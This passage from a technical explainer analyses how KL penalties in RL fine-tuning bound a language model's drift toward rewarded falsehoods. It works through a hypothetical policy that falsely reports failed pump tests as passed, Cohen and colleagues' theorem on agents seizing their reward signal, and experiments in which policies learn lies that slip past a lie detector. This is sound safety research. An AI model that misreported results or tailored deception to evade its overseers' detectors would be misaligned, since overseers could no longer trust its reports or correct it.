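The probability of the next token a is the probability of s followed by a, divided by the probability of s. The overall normalizer Z cancels:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

The optimum therefore raises the probability of any token that makes a high reward more likely later, even if the token is harmless in itself. In the pump example, g(s) is the chance that the reference model will finish s as a false pass. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z(s) is 1 + g(s)(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, a phrase that raises this chance from 0.1% to 1% becomes 9.6 times as likely.

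Suppose the reference model writes a false "passed" only after it describes the test in a sentence instead of a table and then leaves out the pressure readings. Each of these three choices has a 10% probability given the ones before it, so p is again 0.001.

| Choice | Reference | Tilted optimum at β = 0.1 | KL contributed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the test in a sentence | 10% | 96.1% | 2.05 |
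| Leaves out the readings | 10% | 99.6% | 2.18 |
| Writes "passed" | 10% | 99.96% | 2.20 |

The total is 6.43 nats and the policy misreports 96% of the failed tests, the same as if the whole change fell on one word. But no choice is more than ten times as likely as under the reference, whereas that one word would be 957 times as likely.

Spreading the change over more steps makes it smaller at each one. If a false pass required thirty successive choices, each with a reference probability of 79%, p would again be about 0.001. A policy that always made those choices would always write a false pass, but its log ratio at each step would be only 0.23, and each choice would be the one the reference model already preferred.

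That case is contrived, since few real claims depend on thirty separate conditions. How widely the total log ratio is spread across tokens depends on how early the claim becomes predictable from the reference model's text. The log ratios over the output still sum to the same large number, but no single word accounts for it.

Training may not find this optimum, partly because implementations differ in whether they penalize an early token for the divergence that follows it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the gradient of the total KL, which weights each token by its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens, with the gradient of a token-level loss, which uses only the token's own log ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that an early token changes which texts can follow, and so changes the later KL terms. In the pump example, the words that lead to a false pass would get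 credit for the judge's approval, but a token-level loss wouldn't penalize them for the divergence that follows. It would therefore penalize leading up to a false claim less than the total KL would.

### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that a summed KL penalty restrains content much more than decisions. They divide a model's reasoning into long stretches of content and the brief decisions between them to stop or try again. An attempt at a problem has hundreds of content tokens, each with its own KL term, but only one term for the decision that follows. They use this imbalance to explain why reinforcement learning teaches models when to revise an answer. In their arithmetic experiments, most of the improvement came from better decisions.

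The argument would apply to a safety verdict too, but counting terms isn't enough to establish that. Content adds more to the penalty than a decision does only if many of its tokens have changed. In the one-word pump example, the other 999 tokens add nothing, so the decision accounts for the entire penalty. That penalty is small because it grows only logarithmically as the choice becomes rarer, not because the other tokens outnumber the decision.

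Researchers can measure whether training leaves next-token probabilities nearly unchanged at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used DAPO, without a KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO and constrained the updates more tightly. The researchers compared the trained and original models' next-token probabilities at every position in solutions that the trained models had written to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

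Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Changes were larger on average near the start of a response and, to a lesser degree, at the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, changed far more positions, so not all fine-tuning changes so few positions.

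They then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. The original model generated each solution, except that the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly.

| Trained model and test | Tokens replaced per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
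| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |

Substituting 13 to 280 of the trained model's tokens into each of the original model's responses recovered roughly the whole gain from training. Conversely, when the trained model wrote the solution and the original model chose 29 to 181 of the tokens, accuracy fell to about the original level or below it. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they changed the reasoning that followed. A reviewer who inspected the changed words one at a time might find nothing wrong.

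Most changes favoured words that the original model already ranked highly. At positions with a large divergence, over 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were among the original model's top three, and only about 5% had an original probability below 1%. For SimpleRL, the share below 1% was near zero. These models rarely promoted a word as unlikely as "passed" in the one-word example, but a model could build a false claim from several ordinary choices without promoting such a word.

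Meng and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to tokens whose probabilities were changing quickly. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from concentrating on the changing tokens.

The experiments show that changing a small share of tokens can greatly change the result of a long output. They measured correct answers to mathematics problems, not deception, and the Jensen–Shannon figures can't be converted into a KL budget. The total KL can also be large even when most positions are near zero. Meng and colleagues prove that positions below a chosen threshold contribute a total KL of at most the threshold times the number of such positions. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 1,000 such positions, that bound is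 10 nats, although the researchers expect the real figure to be much lower.

Their cutoff for a large divergence, 0.1, would also be a poor way to detect false claims. If the policy raised the probability of "passed" from 0.1% to 20%, it would misreport one failed pump in five, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence at that word would be only 0.07. For their main measurements, they also kept only the most likely words, enough to cover 70% of the probability. Under that rule, "failed" would be the only word left for both models, and the measured divergence would be zero. They report that sparsity held up when they used estimates of the full distributions, but a general pattern across thousands of positions can hold under both measurements even if one of them hides a change at a particular word.

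Sparsity also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same measurement to other models and found that GRPO left them close to the originals at most positions. RLRT, which the paper introduces to encourage exploration, changed many more positions. It was over ten times as likely as the other methods to give the top rank to a token that the original model had given a probability below 0.001.

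Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Vassoyan and others to ignore the KL penalty on critical tokens, where it matters most, so that models explore more. That may help with mathematics, where a program checks the answer. But if "passed" counted as a critical token in the pump assessment, the judge would still reward the false claim and the KL penalty would no longer discourage it.

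## What 10 or 20 nats allow when the reference is a learned imitator

We have treated the reference model as honest because it rarely misreports the pump's test. But a reference model usually starts as an imitator, trained to predict text that people wrote, and developers may trust those people more than the model's imitation of them. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to an imitator while doing things the people it imitates would never do. The paper, which also appeared at a conference (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), contains a theorem about an idealized learner and an experiment with total KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

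### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. Suppose the people's coin never lands heads, the imitator's coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. The people's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and the policy's is zero. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because its coin sometimes lands heads and theirs never does.

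Training an imitator naturally leaves some probability on things people never write. It minimizes the KL divergence of the human distribution from the imitator's, which is large if the imitator gives a low probability to something people often write but barely increases if it gives a small probability to something they never write. An imitator that has seen 1,000 correct assessments and no false ones also has little basis for a false-pass rate far below one in 1,000.

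Suppose the engineers who write pump assessments report a failed test as a pass once in a million failures, and the imitator does so once in 1,000. The engineers' divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A policy that reports half of the failures as passes is 2.76 nats from the imitator but 6.21 nats from the engineers. If developers could measure divergence from the engineers, a limit of 2.76 nats would allow false passes on at most 24% of failed tests, instead of the 50% allowed by the same limit measured from the imitator.

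### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues study how large this gap can become for Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every possible predictive program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so shorter programs count for more. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weights of programs that predicted them well. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

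The theorem concerns a single long sequence of alternating actions and observations. Trusted people choose the first actions, so a Bayesian learner that predicts the later actions is imitating those people. A policy then chooses the actions and tries to maximize a utility function, such as total reward, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit.

An *event* is a set of possible histories, such as those in which the agent has just done something likely to send an email to the White House. An event is unprecedented if it hasn't happened before, and simple if a short program can recognize it. By the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility while keeping its total KL from the imitator within a limit. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal. It has no term for how long the policy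 then runs or how safely the imitated people behaved.

Write ξ for the imitator, h for the history up to the event E, U for the utility function and V* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach from h. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. For any v below V*, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

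$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \quad \text{bits}.$$

The divergence covers every action from the event to the end of the agent's life, under whichever observations make it largest. The constant d is the length of the remaining code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The third term appears because the search needs a number to determine when to stop. Because v can be anything below V*, we can round the product to a few binary digits, and the term then grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length.

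The result matters for safety only if achieving nearly maximal utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can permanently earn the highest reward only by taking control of its reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

### Why the cost is paid only once

The proof adds an instruction to each program in the imitator's mixture. Once E has happened, the modified program finds a policy with expected utility above v and follows it. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the modified program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

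Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio between their weights. Since every program has such a variant, more than a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that follow π after the event. For any sequence of later actions a, this gives

$$\xi(a) > 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)} < \Delta \ln 2.$$

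The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio, so it stays below Δ ln 2 nats however many actions the policy takes. As the policy acts, the imitator gives more weight to the programs that predicted those actions. It soon assigns the new behaviour high probability, so continuing that behaviour adds little divergence.

More data from the people would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "this is step T", which is always new when it occurs and is no harder to describe than the number T. Some very large numbers, such as 2¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions. A policy can copy the imitator until such a step arrives without using any of its KL budget.

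### Checking the units

Program lengths are in bits, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats, so the proof gives a bound of 0.693Δ nats. The theorem as stated in 2024 divides the program length by log 2 instead of multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, that gives 1.44Δ nats, which is a valid upper bound but about twice as large as necessary. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1 and the bound is Δ bits, which matches the proof.

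Ten nats is 14.4 bits, and 20 nats is 28.9 bits. The theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy within 20 nats only if the event, the goal, the stopping number and the search code together take fewer than 29 bits. Cohen and colleagues call d, the length of the search code, small but don't calculate it. Code for a search and Bayes' rule would take far more than 29 bits in any ordinary programming language.

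If the total were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. A total budget of 20 nats might well exclude such a policy, but 693 nats spread over a million actions would average only 0.0007 nats per action. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-action limit. Evidence about budgets as small as 10 or 20 nats has to come from the experiment.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

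The experiment used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unchanged Mixtral model wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

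Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the policy from learning much. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy network. One output of the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token, and the program then mixes the policy's proposed distribution with the reference's so that the divergence from the reference equals that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

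With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. This increases the total reward because each reply is rewarded separately and empty replies are short. For example, if an empty exchange took 10 tokens and an ordinary one took 50, then 25 empty exchanges would earn 12.5, while five ordinary ones of the same total length would earn at most 5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies.

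Most of the KL divergence came from the first few responses. Once a transcript contains several empty lines in a row, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the silence adds little. With 10 nats, the policy couldn't ensure silence or change the spacing, but it used nearly all its budget to make empty replies more likely and succeeded part of the time.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the first of the two.

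| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so this judge clearly preferred the less optimized teacher. The results come from only three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

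They also argue that the 10-nat policy's KL divergence from the people whose text Mixtral imitates was more than 10 nats. With a 10-nat budget, a policy can always produce a behavior only if the reference produces it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 collected conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess about the training data, and the 10-nat policy was silent only some of the time. If it produced such conversations half the time, their frequency in the collected data would have to be below about one in 2 billion to support the same conclusion.

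### Longer conversations with the same budget

Cohen and colleagues trained the policies further on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the total budget, which halved the average KL per token. At 10 nats, the share of empty replies stayed about the same. At 20 nats it rose, because more of each conversation came after the switch to silence. If the average KL per token determined how different a policy looks, the share should have fallen in both cases.

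The 20-nat policy in the longer conversations had the same per-token budget as the 10-nat policy in the shorter ones, about 0.04 nats, but it was silent much more consistently. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL, because a per-token average can hide this change just as it hides the KL from one false word. The change affects most of the conversation, but the imitator assigns high probability to nearly all of it after a few early lines.

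### From silence to false claims

The teacher's silence wasn't deceptive, because the teacher made no claim that a judge might wrongly believe, and anyone who read the transcripts would notice the silence immediately. The experiment shows that a small KL budget can allow a large and lasting change in behaviour when the reward is flawed, but it didn't test whether a model would learn to misreport something the judge can't check.

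The theorem's proof does suggest how a series of lies could use fewer nats than our earlier calculation implies. If the reference's errors are independent, a policy that is certain to make five false reports uses 34.5 nats, and one that is certain to make 5,000 uses about 34,500. Suppose instead that the reference is the theorem's learner, and that the rule "from the first repair of the new year, report every test as passed" adds 20 bits to a program's length. If no earlier data bear on that rule, a policy can follow it using at most 13.9 nats, however many tests there are.

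This extension to false claims is inferred from the proof and is not a finding of the paper. It also depends on how a real language model treats new situations. The ideal learner keeps some weight on every rule that fits past data, including rules that change abruptly on a given date. A neural network might assign a higher probability to honest reporting continuing, in which case false reports would be rarer under the reference and would use more of the policy's KL budget.

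Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They acknowledge that Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment supports the idea that an imitator gives some probability to simple, unlikely behaviour and that training can make that behaviour more likely. It doesn't support the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward.

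The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online forum discussion, suggests that training which shifts probabilities in small steps is unlikely to produce bizarre solutions unless the model has already succeeded with something similar. One reply objects that a KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still exploit the reward in fluent paragraphs. The silent teacher partly fits both views. Sampling would almost never produce a complete pattern as rare as 20 nats allows, one in 485 million, but a policy can start with one empty reply and add more over time.

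### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. They argue that a different distance measure could be worse. Total variation distance, for example, measures the largest change in any event's probability. Under a limit on it, the best policy increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference copies the people perfectly. A limit of 10 percentage points would allow a false pass 10% of the time even if the reference never wrote one, whereas any finite KL budget would forbid false passes in that case.

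The proposed imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns, rather than averaging over all its candidate models. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

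Suppose three candidate models remain plausible when a new type of pump fails its test. They assign probabilities of 60%, 95% and 99% to an honest report, and 40%, 5% and 1% to a false pass. An equally weighted average would give the false pass about 15%. The cautious imitator gives the honest report 60% and the false pass 1%, and asks for help in the other 39% of cases.

A parameter α controls how many candidates stay in the set, and a smaller α keeps more. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability for each action is then never higher than the people's own, so the policy's log ratio relative to the imitator is never lower than its log ratio relative to the people. For every policy π, with ν_α for the cautious imitator and μ for the people,

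$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

A policy within 20 nats of this imitator is therefore within 20 nats of the people. If the people never take an action, the policy can't take it either. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

This removes the difference between the imitator and the people it imitates, but a small KL still doesn't guarantee honesty. If the engineers themselves misreport one failed test in 1,000, a policy can misreport every failed test with a KL of 6.91 nats.

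The method also needs people to be available, because the policy must be able to ask for help when no action fits its limit. The cubes of the help-request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare, but their total number can keep growing. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this guarantee and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

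Nobody can run this imitator as defined, because it has to weigh every possible program. Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that the limit would rule out some of what a superhuman system could achieve, since a useful new method may be one no person would have tried.

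A follow-up paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL limit and uses the learner's uncertainty as a warning. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a simple unprecedented event, the prior still gives some weight to programs in which the reward is −L from then on. If the expected value falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, chooses the next action. The possibility of abrupt change, which under a KL limit lets a policy switch behavior while using little of the KL budget, here leads to the mentor taking control.

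Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the reward-maximizing policy never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, which also doubles the upper bound on how often the agent expects to hand over control for safety. This agent is not computable either, and it avoids both beneficial and harmful novelty. It might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who took over the original agent could be unable to stop that successor.

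## What happens in training: when models learn the rewarded falsehood and when they do not

Real training adjusts a neural network in small steps, using a finite number of samples, and can stop far from the tilted optimum. The model may never learn a falsehood that the optimum favours, or training may make a falsehood more widespread when the optimum would not.

### Rare falsehoods may never turn up

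On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on outputs it has just written, so it can directly reinforce a falsehood only if one of those outputs contains it. If the reference model writes a false pass with probability 0.001, a group of 64 assessments of failed pumps contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. Among 10,000 such assessments, about ten are false passes. If the probability is one in a million, 10,000 assessments have a 1% chance of containing a false pass, and training will most likely end before the judge rewards one.

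GRPO strongly reinforces a false pass when one turns up. If one false pass in a group of 64 earns 1 and the honest assessments earn 0, the false pass gets an advantage of 7.9 and each honest assessment gets −0.13. In the 94% of groups without a false pass, every advantage is zero, so the judge's verdicts don't change the policy.

Rarity slows learning far more than it raises the KL cost. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, a study of reinforcement learning on a very small model, give the update for a policy that has a separate adjustable score θ for each output. The policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Gradient ascent on the average reward J then changes each score at the rate

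$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

If the only outputs are a false pass with reward 1 and an honest report with reward 0, the expected reward J equals the rate of false passes, q. The log odds of a false pass grow at the rate 2q(1 − q), which is close to zero when q is small. Solving this differential equation gives the time, in arbitrary units, for the rate of false passes to reach 50%.

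| Reference probability | Training time to reach 50% | Least total KL at 50% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 506 | 2.76 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 6.21 |

Making the falsehood a thousand times rarer multiplies the training time by almost 1,000, while the KL divergence needed to learn it only a little more than doubles. For a falsehood that starts at one in 1,000, nearly nine-tenths of the training time passes before the rate reaches 1%, so a developer who checked early would see little change. These times assume exact gradients and no KL penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens them, but the rate of a rare falsehood still rises slowly at first.

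A falsehood that is rarely sampled at first is more likely to be learned if training can approach it gradually. Suppose the reference describes the test result vaguely in 1% of assessments, and one in 10,000 of those vague assessments also claims a pass, so that one assessment in a million contains a false pass. If the judge gives vague assessments slightly more reward than plain reports of failure, training will make them common. Once nearly every assessment is vague, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing a false pass, up from 1%.

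Developers can also supply the falsehood by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain it. Li and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and others in which supervised fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to amplify the cheating.

### An experiment that paid for lies

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) directly tested whether a model learns a falsehood that earns more reward than the truth. It introduced DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counted as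 deceptive if it contradicted the background information, whatever the model intended.

A lie detector, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations, checked the answers. A truthful answer earned 1, an undetected lie earned 2, and a detected lie earned −1. These rewards stand in for a cheap labeller who prefers the lie and a more careful labeller who rejects it if the detector catches it and sends it to them.

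Cundy and Gleave converted the rewards into simulated preferences with the Bradley–Terry model and fitted a reward model to them. In these preferences, an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. They report that a detected lie did so about 5% of the time, although the stated rewards imply 12%.

Cundy and Gleave started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that lied in about 22% of its answers to these questions. They fine-tuned it on the preferred answers to make the reference model, which they describe as not lying at a substantial rate. They then trained the reference model in two ways. GRPO used the policy's own answers, in groups of eight. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an off-policy method, used only the fixed pairs of answers in the data.

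The table gives the results for three of the trained policies, each on 100 test questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in labelling | Lies in the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the experiments, GRPO policies lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

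Lying indiscriminately would have earned less reward than answering truthfully in all of these runs. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3t, which is 0.29 at t = 0.57, while a truthful answer earns 1. The GRPO policy did better because it learned to write mostly the kind of lie the detector missed, which earned 2, much as the pump policy came to favour false passes with invented pressure readings.

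DPO had less opportunity to learn which lies earned the most reward, because it trained on only one pair of answers to each question. At 82% detection, the lie was labeled the better answer in about 17–23% of pairs, depending on the figure used for detected lies. The DPO policy's 15% rate of lying is close to what it would get by copying the labels. In theory, DPO has the same tilted optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here training stopped well short of it.

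### The KL penalty kept some of these policies honest

Cundy and Gleave set the KL coefficient β to 0.1 by default. They applied it to the log ratio of the whole answer, without dividing by the number of tokens, so β is a coefficient on total KL, as in the formula for the tilted optimum. They limited answers to 103 tokens.

When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the policy's deception rate fell towards zero as β increased, but at values below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less, apparently because the detector missed too few lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. β had no significant effect on DPO, whose deception rate stayed below 10% at that level of detection even when β was tiny.

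A KL penalty can prevent a model from learning a rewarded lie, and Cundy and Gleave attribute part of the honesty they observed to it. The penalty also kept the answers readable. They were varied and fluent at β = 0.1, but all followed a single template at β = 0.001.

The break-even formula predicts this direction but not the values of β. Suppose the reference lies in 5% of its answers and the detector misses 30% of those lies. Undetected lies then make up 1.5% of answers and truthful answers 95%. With a reward gap of 1, undetected lies should become as likely as truthful answers at β = 1/ln(0.95/0.015), or about 0.24, and should reach 90% at about 0.16. Cundy and Gleave report that rate only for β below 0.05. The trained policies therefore seem to have been more honest than the formula predicts, though the comparison is rough because deception changed abruptly with detector accuracy near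 70%.

The most likely reason is that the reward model learned a smaller gap than intended, because it had to infer from noisy preferences which lies the detector would miss. A learned gap of about 0.3 would put the 90% point at β = 0.05. Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact reward values instead of preferences, GRPO generally produced more deception. Honest policies then appeared only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the reward model trained on preferences.

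That second reward model recognized 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of lies, and 55% when it caught 70%. Between those two settings, the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone explains so large a jump. Under the odds formula, the odds of a lie grow exponentially with the gap, which makes the jump less surprising. If the rate of undetected lies starts at 1.5% and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.3 raises it to 24% and a gap of 0.6 raises it to 86%.

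The paper gives deception rates by β but not the KL divergence of the trained policies. We can still bound the divergence for the GRPO policy that lied 93% of the time. If the reference lied in 5% of answers, that change takes at least 2.5 nats. If the reward model had the intended scale and training improved the penalized objective, β times the KL can't exceed the increase in average reward, which is at most about 1. The total KL would then be at most about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and about 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The second limit is too high to be a practical constraint on an answer of 103 tokens.

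These experiments used one data set and simulated labellers. Models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models will keep the penalty this strong, since training recipes for reasoning models use increasingly low values of β.

### How honest the reference is, and how biased the judge

The odds formula multiplies the reference odds of a falsehood by the reward factor, so both should affect the final policy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examined this in policies trained under a KL constraint. For each of fourteen sets of experiments, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the final policy's rate of undetected deception from the reference model's own rate and how strongly the reward model preferred deceptive answers.

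In twelve of the fourteen sets, the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. This fits the formula, but it is weak evidence that the effects are equal, since a small set of experiments may miss a real difference. Larger reward models preferred deception more strongly, yet baseline deception fell with scale because larger reference models deceived less, which more than offset the worse rewards. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so how well it limits deception depends on how honest the reference model is about the question being asked.

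### Rewards on one prompt change the answers to others

The tilted optimum treats every prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding one answer therefore also changes the answers to other prompts. Li and colleagues studied this in a model small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly.

The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Each answer was one of 100 two-digit strings. For each question, a program gave a reward of 1 for the correct answer and for one designated wrong answer. No designated wrong answer was correct for any other question.

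Accepted answers earn the same reward whether they are true or false, so the tilted optimum keeps the relative odds of true and false ones the same as in the reference model. Li and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were false on each question, then averaged it over the questions. The average was 12.8% before reinforcement learning and would still be 12.8% at the optimum for every β, so any change must come from the way training works.

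They then varied the number of questions on which the same wrong answer counted, from a single question for each wrong answer to all 64 for one string, such as "23". The number of accepted wrong answers was the same at both extremes, so a simple audit of the program's error rate could not distinguish them. The table gives the change in the false share after training without a KL penalty, averaged over ten runs.

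| Learning rate | A different wrong answer for each question | The same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 points | −5.1 points |
| 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points |
| 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| 0.01 | +21.0 points | +86.9 points |

At each of these learning rates, a wrong answer did better when it was accepted on every question, but whether it ended above or below its starting share depended on the learning rate. The average can also hide large differences between runs. In the +2.8 case, the final false share ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run ended slightly below its starting share.

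A short calculation explains most of the pattern. Let V be the share of the model's answers that the program accepts, and u the share of questions that accept a particular wrong answer. Training compares each reward with the average, so an accepting question gives the wrong answer an advantage of 1 − V and a rejecting question gives it −V. If all questions influence one another equally and the model gives the wrong answer equally often on each, the total effect is proportional to

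$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V.$$

A wrong answer accepted on all 64 questions has u = 1 and gains probability throughout training. A wrong answer accepted on only one question has u = 1/64 and loses probability even on that question, because training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to give it. V starts near 0.5 and rises as the model improves, so an answer accepted on two-thirds of the questions could gain probability at first and lose it later.

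Li and colleagues present this calculation as a guide to the direction of one effect. Other effects of sharing were about as large in their model, and the calculation can't explain why the highest learning rate in the table amplified even the wrong answers accepted for only one question. They confirmed that sharing caused the difference between the two columns by giving each question its own copy of the network. The number of questions for which a wrong answer was accepted then no longer mattered. Where the shared network had amplified the common wrong answer, the separate copies reduced the false share by 9 points and answered 96% of the questions correctly.

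Whether training reinforces a mistake also depends on which questions the model already makes it on. In another experiment, the starting model gave the same wrong string about equally often on every question, and the only difference between questions was whether the program accepted it. Training then suppressed the string unless the program accepted it on all 64 questions. In the main experiment, the model had learned each wrong answer mostly on the questions where the program accepted it, so there was less for training to suppress on the questions where the program rejected it.

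With plain gradient descent in place of the usual optimizer, the model ended up giving the common wrong answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. The starting model gave that answer with an average probability of 3.55%, so always giving it requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least 3.3 nats per question. Always answering correctly would earn the same reward and require only about 1.1 nats on average, judging from the target probabilities in the model's supervised training. A KL penalty would therefore have favoured correct answers.

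A KL penalty does not always help, though. Where each question had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced the false share by 10.4 points. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to the reference model's and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty holds a policy to the reference's mix of true and false answers, which hurts if training would have improved that mix. Li and colleagues calculated the KL exactly in the objective, but they report results by β and give no KL values.

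They also compared two ways to repair a faulty program. One removed a wrong answer that was accepted on every question, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. Developers who can correct only some of a judge's mistakes should start with those that the model also makes on many prompts.

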